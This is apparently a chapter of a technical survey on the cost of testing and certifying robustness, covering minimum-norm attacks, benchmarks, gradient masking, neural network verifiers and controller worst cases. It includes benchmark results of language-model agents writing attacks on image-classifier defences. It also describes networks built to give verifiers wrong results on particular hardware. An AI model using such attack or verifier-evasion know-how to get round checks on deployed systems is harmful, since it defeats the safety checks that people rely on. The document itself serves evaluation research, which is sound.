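AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and returns its size. One way to do this is to adjust ε during the search. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack shrinks ε after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The older Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes a sum instead:

size of the perturbation + c × (a penalty until the label changes).

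If c is too small, the label never changes, and if c is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack is slow because it has to search for a good c.

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, where 0 means the model misclassified the original image. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of images with a distance greater than ε, so it is 80% at ε = 2, 60% at 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 10. One run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while a fixed-size attack needs a separate run for each point. Each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a smaller harmful perturbation may exist, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε. The full curve is useful because two models' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues found pairs of models that swapped ranks at perturbation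 sizes above the standard one.

### AttackBench

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks by the size of the perturbations they find. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. An attack designed for a fixed ε repeats its search at different values of ε within the same limit. The benchmark keeps the best perturbation found during the run, whereas many implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

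The true minimum distance is unknown, so AttackBench uses the smallest distance that any of its attacks found for each image. These distances form a reference curve. Let ε₀ be the perturbation size at which the reference curve reaches zero, and let B be the model's ordinary accuracy times ε₀. The optimality score is

(B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the reference curve).

For example, if ordinary accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 10, B is 9. If the area under the reference curve is 4 and the area under the attack's curve is 5, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial perturbation smaller than ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is an average over several models.

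Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD with several target labels scored 97.6% and used an average of 1,213 passes per image. An attack that takes a single gradient step at each perturbation size it tries scored 62.9% with 60 passes. But more passes don't always give a tighter bound. One version of the DeepFool attack used 257 passes and scored only 46.8%.

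The best attacks under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms scored about 93% on CIFAR-10. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best ones sometimes missed smaller perturbations that others found. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, which supports APGD's adaptive step size.

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used software library, scored about 26%. By default, ART runs the attack from five random starting points instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller perturbations. Under the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, one library's APGD scored 97% using the DLR loss, while the original scored 39.1% using cross-entropy. Some implementations of other attacks ran two backward passes per step where one would do.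 Each step then takes three passes instead of two, so a query limit allows a third fewer steps.

Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, several of which made an attack crash. Evaluators will notice a crash, but a weak implementation finishes normally and makes the tested model look more robust than it is. Evaluators can check for this by removing the limit on perturbation size. The attack should then succeed every time, because it could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. Without the limit, one library's version of a boundary attack succeeded on only 38% of images.

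### Comparison with exact distances

The accuracy of AttackBench's reference is limited by the strength of its attacks. Marro and Lombardi's networks were small enough that they could compare the attacks' results with exact distances instead. They published the results as a dataset called UG100.

With slow settings, the pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. With fast settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation gained almost nothing. The error was below 1/255, the smallest possible change to a colour value in an ordinary image file, for more than 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 80% of the MNIST images. A pool of three attacks tracked the exact distances nearly as well as all seven in most comparisons, and the choice of attacks seemed to matter more than their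 number.

A 2% error in distance has little effect on robust accuracy. With ε at 8/255, the evaluator would wrongly count an image as robust only if its true distance lay between about 7.84/255 and 8/255.

The overestimates were also regular enough that the true distance could be predicted from the attack's result with a simple linear formula. An evaluator could correct the result this way, but the corrected distance would be an estimate, not a bound.

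These results may not carry over to larger and more accurate models, since none of the networks classified more than 56% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the cases that the solver couldn't settle, and attacks may do worse on those. The networks had ordinary or robust training, without any extra component that could hide their gradients.

### Faster attacks

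Because AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, researchers have developed a series of replacements that need less. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), Liu, Peng and Tang use an algorithm to assemble the sequence of attacks, which Croce and Hein had chosen by hand for AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports lower robust accuracy than earlier methods on nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations. Its attack learns which starting points work well against a given model and abandons images that look hard to attack. Abandoning an image can leave a harmful perturbation unfound, though it can't produce a false success.

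Pan and colleagues' constraint-relaxation attack saves much more. It takes 150 steps towards each of a few likely wrong labels and halves the step size every 30 steps. During the first ten steps of each block of 30, the perturbation may exceed ε by one step size, so the search can cross a region that would otherwise block it. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to within ε and stops if that copy fools the model, so every success respects the original limit.

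In tests on 105 models from RobustBench, the new attack found more harmful inputs than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. On the top CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 73.71% with 7,241 passes per image, while the new attack lowered it to 73.59% with 173. At those rates, testing 10,000 images takes about 1.7 million passes instead of 72 million.

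On one model, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had failed to break. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them, so the extra successes don't look like luck. The standard test misses some harmful inputs, although 18 images out of 10,000 would change robust accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

The relaxation probably explains little of the saving. When Pan and colleagues removed it and kept all other settings the same, the attack did about as well as AutoAttack on the top three CIFAR-10 models. Most of the saving seems to come from leaving out Square and FAB and from restarting only on images that had nearly failed. On one large network, AutoAttack's other stages added little to its DLR stage, which alone reached a robust accuracy of 67.78% with 1,291 passes per image. The full sequence used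 6,666 passes to reach 67.73%.

It is unclear whether these savings would hold on new kinds of defence. All 105 models came from an established ranking, Pan and colleagues tested only the ℓ∞ norm, and the attack depends on gradients throughout. Scionis and colleagues tested their budget-limited attack combinations on 13 models they hadn't used to design them, and the average score was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the 17 design models. But these combinations also use only gradient attacks, and they warn that the combinations can't faithfully test a defence that obscures its gradients. On the gradient-masking model that Melis and colleagues tested, an evaluator without Square would have missed about 11 percentage points of successful attacks.

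### Why more steps don't cure gradient masking

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent stays where it started, whether it runs for 100 steps or 100,000. The model may still be easy to fool, because a change of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale moves many values to the next level.

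Square can exploit this without gradients, but it may need thousands of forward passes per image. An analyst who knows about the rounding can use less computation by applying it in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. This gives a usable, approximate gradient for the same computation as an ordinary one.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions of the image. With 20 versions, each step takes 20 times as much computation. Averaging improved AutoAttack's results very little on the models that Melis and colleagues tested. An evaluator has to know something about the defence to decide whether averaging is worth the extra computation.

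### Adaptive attacks and expert labour

This kind of analysis makes adaptive attacks laborious. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of those defences had already tried their own adaptive attacks, but incompletely. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

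A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They observed that experts' attacks reuse the same building blocks, such as a choice of loss, a search method and a way of getting round a component that blocks gradients. Their program searches through combinations of these blocks for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more harmful inputs than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. This is an exception to Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion, but the program can only combine blocks that somebody has already given it.

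An AI agent could in principle read about a defence and devise a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They gave agents built on language models a defence's code and its description, usually the published paper. The agent had to write a program that produced images to fool the defence. Anyone can check the result by running the defended model on the images.

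Collecting the defences also took a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues started from about 612,000 papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code still didn't run after a few hours of manual effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code implements published ideas and is written to be easy to read.

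An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The most successful agent on the real defences broke 21% of them but only 54% of the course defences. A test using only the course defences would therefore have overstated both agents' success against real defences and ranked the two in the wrong order.

Including a published attack on a defence in the agents' instructions didn't significantly improve their success rate, which suggests that they had more trouble implementing an attack than finding the idea for one. A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is weak, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings. A gradient-free search that requires no understanding of how the defences work would also break some of them.

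These results date from March 2025. Agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so the 21% is probably well below what current AI agents could achieve.

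## The cost of proving that no adversarial input exists

When an attack fails on an image, only a proof can show that the image is robust. A verifier looks for a proof by bounding the network's outputs over the allowed region. If the bounds show that the correct class scores highest across the whole region, no allowed perturbation changes the label. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proven is true. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always finds either a proof or an adversarial input. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown".

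### Interval bounds

The cheapest verifiers replace every number in the network with a range. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, and the inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r. The outputs then have

midpoint = Wm + b

half-width = |W|r,

where |W| holds the same weights without their minus signs. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). Each layer needs two multiplications of the size that a forward pass performs once, so interval bounds cost about as much as two forward passes.

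These bounds are always valid but often far too wide, because the calculation treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds the two results. The total is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum and the difference separately, each between −2 and 2, so it bounds the total between −4 and 4. The error compounds with depth. After ten layers that each compute a sum and a difference, the outputs lie between −32 and 32, but the interval bounds are −1,024 and 1,024.

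Real networks show the same growth. In digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside the network with interval bounds. The output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Linear bounds

Verifiers in the CROWN family avoid much of this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Let z be the total that enters a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the node is undecided, and CROWN encloses its output between two lines:

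λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the sum-and-difference example, the x₂ terms cancel and the bounds are exact.

The extra precision takes a lot of computation because every undecided node needs its own l and u, and computing them requires a separate substitution back to the inputs. For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, a forward pass takes about Ln² multiplications, while lower and upper linear bounds for all the neurons take about L²n³. That is Ln times as many, or roughly one forward pass per neuron, so a network with six layers of 256 neurons would need the equivalent of about 1,500 forward passes. Convolutional layers need less computation because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer.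 A hybrid method also reduces the computation by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output, which adds about ten forward passes for a classifier with ten classes.

A version called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Each step repeats much of the substitution, so the running time grows with the number of steps.

A tiny network shows what each method can achieve. It feeds x, which lies between −1 and 1, into two identical ReLU nodes and subtracts one output from the other:

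output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

If a network computes max(0, x) at two separate nodes, for x between −1 and 1, and subtracts one from the other, its output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each node a range of 0 to 1, so it bounds the difference between −1 and 1. Linear bounds limit the output to at most (x + 1)/2 − λx, where λ is the slope of the lower bound on the subtracted node. A slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper limit of 1, no better than interval arithmetic. The best slope, ½, gives an upper limit of ½ and, by symmetry, a lower limit of −½. No slope gives the exact value of 0, because the verifier bounds each node separately and doesn't use the fact that the two are equal.

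Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the remaining error. Both nodes output x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so their difference is 0 in either case. The split still needs the symbolic bounds, because interval arithmetic alone gives a range of −1 to 1 on the half from 0 to 1.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers apply this kind of split to whole networks. They first compute bounds for the full region. If these don't settle the question, they pick an undecided ReLU, create one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and compute new bounds for each. They drop a case as soon as the bounds prove it safe. The search ends when no cases remain, when it finds a harmful input, or when time runs out.

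A verifier that splits on k undecided ReLUs may have to check up to 2^k cases. For k = 30 that is about a billion, but proving a branch safe after five splits eliminates 2^25 of them, or about 34 million. Tighter bounds prove branches safe after fewer splits but take longer to compute, so the verifier with the tightest bounds is not necessarily the fastest. Certification is coNP-complete, so no pruning rule can keep the running time polynomial on every network unless P = NP.

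The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the active-or-inactive conditions into the linear bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case and can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, ten rounds of splitting covered 6,236 cases with 0.2 GB of memory. With batches eight times larger, ten rounds covered 49,888 cases with 1.5 GB.

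### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best comparison of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. That year's main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Each benchmark's average time limit was between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, and the limits for all instances added up to 132 hours per tool. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost. One had 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two had a single GPU each (a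 V100 with 16 GB of memory or an A10G with 24 GB).

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. These are the results for the six tools that solved the most instances, and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool:

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
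| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,325 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,382 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The last column combines time-outs with crashes, "unknown" results and benchmarks that a tool didn't enter; the organizers don't count time-outs separately. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months, with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, doing most of the work.

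SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. On a machine with no GPU, it found 85% as many harmful inputs as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the extra computation in a complete verifier therefore goes into proofs, at least on these benchmarks. The benchmarks' designers often chose hard cases. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. On that benchmark, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 harmful inputs, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust and SuperSimple proved none.

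The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. It proved 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 of its instances, but these had at most 100 variables, and random formulas of that size are usually easy.

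Verifying small networks has become much faster. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The competition can't catch every false proof, because it rejects a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known attack, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about its transformer proofs.

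### What a time-out does to certified accuracy

A time-out says nothing about whether the image is robust, but certified accuracy counts it as a failure. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers that had special training to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 2/255:

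| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the time-outs to the certified accuracy, treating every undecided image as robust. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network could still be more robust. Part of the difference may come from the verifier timing out more often on the wider network.

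Undecided images also take the most time. The 1,433 time-outs on the wide network took about 400 hours, and the 2,994 across all six networks in the experiment took over 830. A longer time limit can only raise certified accuracy, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

Some researchers exclude time-outs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* excludes them from its robustness statistics, with a limit of 45 seconds per query and time-out rates of 1% to 5% in its main results. Suppose a verifier proves 80 of 100 images robust, finds adversarial inputs for 15 and times out on five. Certified accuracy is 80%, and the true robust accuracy lies between 80% and 85%. Excluding the time-outs gives 80/95, or 84.2%, which is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The difference is small when time-out rates are low, but it favours networks that are hard to verify.

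Certified accuracy also depends on the hardware, because a faster machine resolves more cases before the time limit. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds (2026)* used a quarter of an H100 chip to approximate the speed of the competition's V100, with a limit of five minutes per property. The study trained ten networks per dataset, differing only in random seed, and tested each on 100 inputs. If every query ran to the limit, testing one perturbation size would take 83 hours per dataset. Repeating a certification across seeds therefore takes much more computation than repeating an accuracy test.

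### Larger networks and more GPUs

Verifiers often run out of memory before they run out of time. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that reduces both memory use and running time. Much of the work in computing linear bounds depends only on how the layers connect, so Scepter does that part once per architecture and reuses the result for every image. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was 5.7 times faster than the library behind α,β-CROWN.

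On one A100 chip with 80 GB of memory, Scepter computed linear bounds for a ResNet50 with 2.9 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the ResNet50 and out of time on the VGG-16. But the perturbation sizes were only 0.00004 and 0.000075 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a hundredth and a fiftieth of one step in an 8-bit colour value, so the region around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. The experiment shows that the computation can finish on networks of this size, but not that they can be certified at 8/255, the much larger perturbation size that attack benchmarks use. Evaluators who want certificates for large image classifiers usually use randomised smoothing, which relies on sampling.

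Splitting the work between GPUs also makes more memory available. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models, one of which divides the matrix calculations between GPUs. On a network whose main layer had 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs each, or about 1.1 billion weights, this reduced the memory needed from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. For deeper networks, however, the method has to use interval bounds for some hidden neurons to limit communication between the GPUs, and these bounds caused the errors of up to 792.

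The other method stores half the weights on each GPU and assembles a layer's full weights only while using them. It produced the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With branch and bound, it saved almost no memory. A digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB for its slopes, because every undecided ReLU has its own adjustable slopes for each case. On the largest CIFAR-100 network, each of the two GPUs used slightly more memory than a single GPU needed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory but not run time, so their experiments don't show whether a second GPU makes verification faster.

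### Training a network to be verifiable

Changing the network can save more computation than improving the verifier. During training, a developer can compute interval bounds for each image and penalize the network when the bounds are too loose to prove the correct label. This pushes the network towards narrower ranges and fewer undecided ReLUs. Reducing the number of undecided ReLUs from 30 to 10 cuts the possible cases from about a billion to 1,024, and looser bounds that take less computation may be enough to resolve those.

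One of the competition's benchmarks supports this explanation. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. The benchmark includes both original and rewritten networks, with triple the time limit for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 of the true properties, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 28. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how its designer wrote it, not only on how robust it is.

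The penalty lowers accuracy because it also discourages the network from reacting to small details that help to tell classes apart. At 8/255, verification timed out on only about 1.3% of images for the two CIFAR-10 networks from the same experiment, but their ordinary accuracy was 57% and their certified accuracy about 35%. The top CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench keeps almost 74% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation size, though this is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. That score is higher than the two networks' accuracy on unaltered images. The RobustBench model is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by making a network verifiable.

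Time-outs were more common at 2/255, where the networks kept an accuracy of about 84% on unperturbed inputs. A smaller region allows a weaker penalty, which probably leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealized network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on these networks. An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, so this is mainly a risk with models from an untrusted source.

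Rounding can also break a property without an attacker. The function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which can account for rounding, on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong answer for 3%.

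## Computing a controller's worst case from its equations

A certificate for a network covers one pass from input to output. A controller acts repeatedly, and each command changes the next measurement it reacts to, so its worst case also depends on the equations of motion of the system it controls. If those equations are linear and the only unknown is the disturbance, an evaluator can find the worst case to any desired accuracy with little computation.

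### The H∞ norm

Write the controlled system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bw

z = Cx.

Here x lists the states, such as the drone's height and vertical speed, w is the disturbance, and z is whatever the engineer wants to keep small, such as the deviation from the set height. The matrix A already includes the controller's reactions. The energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the energy of w. The H∞ norm is the largest amplification that a disturbance of finite energy can cause in a stable system that starts at rest:

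H∞ norm = supremum of ‖z‖ / ‖w‖ over all nonzero w.

If the norm is 3, a gust with 1 unit of energy can cause a deviation with at most 9 units of energy. The worst disturbance is a very long burst of a single sine wave, so the norm also equals the system's peak gain over all frequencies. Computing the gain at a few hundred frequencies and taking the highest could miss a narrow peak between two of them.

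The standard method tests a guess γ against all frequencies at once. It builds the Hamiltonian matrix

H = [ A, BBᵀ/γ² ; −CᵀC, −Aᵀ ]

(the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks) and computes its eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue has a real part of zero, the gain equals γ at some frequency, so the norm is at least γ; otherwise the norm is below γ.

Take a system with one state, dx/dt = −2x + 6w and z = x. The eigenvalues λ of its Hamiltonian matrix satisfy

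λ² = 4 − 36/γ².

Suppose the evaluator knows that the norm lies between 1 and 6, and always tests the midpoint of the remaining range. At γ = 3.5, λ² is 1.06, so both eigenvalues are real and the norm is below 3.5. At γ = 2.25, λ² is −3.11 and the eigenvalues are ±1.76i. The gain is therefore 2.25 at a frequency of 1.76 radians per second, so the norm is at least 2.25. At γ = 2.875, λ² is −0.36, so the norm lies between 2.875 and 3.5. The norm is actually 3, where λ² changes sign. Each test halves the range, so 20 tests narrow it by a factor of about a million.

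For a system with n states, H has 2n rows, and the computation needed to find its eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of n, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by about eight. Each test takes around 10 × (2n)³ operations, so 20 tests on a system with 100 states take about 1.6 billion. A language model with 8 billion parameters uses about 2,000 times as many operations to process a 200-token text once.

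The H∞ norm gives the worst case for disturbances with limited energy. A limit on wind speed at every instant is a different threat model, because a steady wind that never stops has infinite energy. With one disturbance and one output, the largest possible deviation is then the top wind speed times the integral of |g(t)|, where g is the system's response to a brief kick. In the example, g(t) is 6e^(−2t), and the integral is again 3. For a system that swings back and forth after a kick, the integral is higher than the H∞ norm.

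### Bounds on μ in practice

Engineers rarely know every entry of A. When constants such as the drone's mass are uncertain, they need the structured singular value μ. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so their software computes upper and lower bounds instead, usually at one frequency at a time, where a single matrix M describes the system.

The lower bound comes from an attack. Let Q be a diagonal matrix that gives each uncertain constant a value between −1 and 1. If QM has a positive real eigenvalue λ, then Δ = Q/λ makes det(I − MΔ) zero. This Δ has size at most 1/λ, so μ is at least λ. Young and Doyle (1990), in *Computation of µ with real and complex uncertainties*, showed that μ equals the largest λ that any allowed Q can produce, and they search for it with a power iteration. An ordinary power iteration multiplies a vector by a matrix repeatedly until the largest eigenvalue dominates.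 Theirs also adjusts Q along the way. Each round takes little computation because it needs only matrix-vector and vector-vector products, but the search may stop at a local maximum.

The upper bound is a certificate because μ can't exceed the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Rescaling M to DMD⁻¹, with a suitable matrix D, changes that factor but not μ, so the software searches for the D that minimizes the factor. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

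In the earlier example, where M has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries 4 and 1, the upper bound without rescaling is 4. Rescaling with a D that has diagonal entries ½ and 1 turns both off-diagonal entries into 2, which lowers the bound to 2. For the lower bound, setting both uncertain constants to 1 gives an eigenvalue of 2. The two bounds are equal, so μ is 2. For larger problems, a gap often remains. The bound computed with D alone allows an uncertain mass to take complex values, so the software adds a second matrix, G, to account for the mass being real.

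Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991), in *µ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*, timed both bounds on random matrices in which 80% of the uncertainties were real. On a workstation of the time, a problem of size 10 took about 10 seconds and one of size 50 took two to three minutes. Making the problem five times larger increased the time 12 to 18 times, which is far from exponential growth. These times are for a single frequency, so a sweep over 100 frequencies at size 10 would have taken about 17 minutes. The bounds were usually close, but a few random systems had large gaps, and one can construct matrices with arbitrarily large gaps.

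Branch and bound can narrow the gap by splitting the range of one real parameter in two at each step. Young and colleagues compared two versions on the same 100 matrices at each size, checking whether μ was below 1 to within about 10%. One version used crude bounds and split one of the widest ranges, chosen at random. Its number of steps grew exponentially with size, and it often hadn't finished after 1,000 steps. The other used the tight bounds and tried splitting every parameter's range before choosing one, which multiplies the work per step by the number of parameters. It finished every problem, and its number of steps grew slowly.

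They concluded that problems with fewer than 100 real parameters were practical to solve, although the crude version might still be faster below about ten. In the worst case, the number of steps still grows exponentially, because one can use any matrix whose first bounds are too far apart to build larger problems with this growth.

### When every uncertainty is real

The lower bound is least reliable when all the uncertain quantities are real constants. *Worst Case Analysis of a Simple MIMO Mass-Spring-Damper System* (Halton, Hayes and Iordanov, 2005) uses standard software to analyze two masses connected by springs and dampers. The six constants were uncertain by 30% to 50%. The power iteration failed to converge, so the software returned no lower bound.

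The usual remedy is to add a little complex uncertainty, 1% in this test. The iteration then converges, but the uncertainty matrix doubles in size, and the lower bound was extremely poor at the frequencies that mattered. The harmful Δ that the iteration finds also depends mostly on the added complex part. Without that part, the real values generally don't destabilize the system, so the engineer doesn't learn which masses and springs to worry about.

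The upper bound can also miss a sharp peak if it is computed at frequencies too far apart. Computed at 300 frequencies, it peaked at 0.92, which would mean that the system is stable for all allowed values. But the peak rose to 1.13 when the bound was computed at 100 frequencies between 0.8 and 1 radian per second, so the first result did not prove stability. Halton and colleagues avoid the grid by treating frequency as another uncertain parameter, which covers a whole interval of frequencies in one calculation. This gave 1.14.

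They took this as proof that some allowed values make the system unstable. But an upper bound above 1 only means that the proof of stability failed, and their best lower bound was 0.52. Every allowed mass, spring and damper has a positive value, and by basic mechanics such a system always loses energy until it comes to rest. So μ is below 1, and the upper bound was too loose to show it.

### Nonlinear systems as a game on a grid

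A drone that tilts steeply or a car that turns sharply doesn't obey linear equations. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles such systems by treating the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, such as a collision, with negative values inside the failure region. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that will occur between time t and the end of the run if both sides play their best. Over a short time step it satisfies

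V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over commands u of min over disturbances d of V(next state, t + Δt) }.

A solver starts at the end of the run, where V equals l, and works backwards. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

Suppose a drone can climb 1 metre per step, the wind can push it down 2 metres per step, and l is the drone's height above the ground. When the drone climbs at its full rate against the strongest wind, it loses 1 metre per step, so V is its height in metres minus the number of steps left. With three steps left, every height up to 3 metres is in the tube.

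The order of the max and the min lets the disturbance depend on the controller's current command, though not on future ones (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*). Real wind doesn't do this, so the calculation is conservative. To test an existing controller, an evaluator drops the maximum and minimizes over the disturbance alone.

This method computes the value at every point of a grid covering the state space, so it can't get stuck at a local peak as a gradient attack can. But the grid quickly becomes too large to store as state variables are added. With 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per point, four variables need 0.8 GB and six need 8 TB. A drone that can move and tilt freely has 12 state variables, which would take 8 × 10²⁴ bytes.

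### Ways around the grid

Graphics processors have made computation on small grids very fast. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a pursuit game with three states and 51 points per state in 9 milliseconds on one workstation chip. A four-state game with 31 points per state takes 16 milliseconds, so a robot could recompute its tube many times a second as the wind changes. With 51 points per state, the four-state game has about seven times as many cells but takes almost 14 times as long (222 milliseconds), mainly because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of states, and they recommend other methods above four states.

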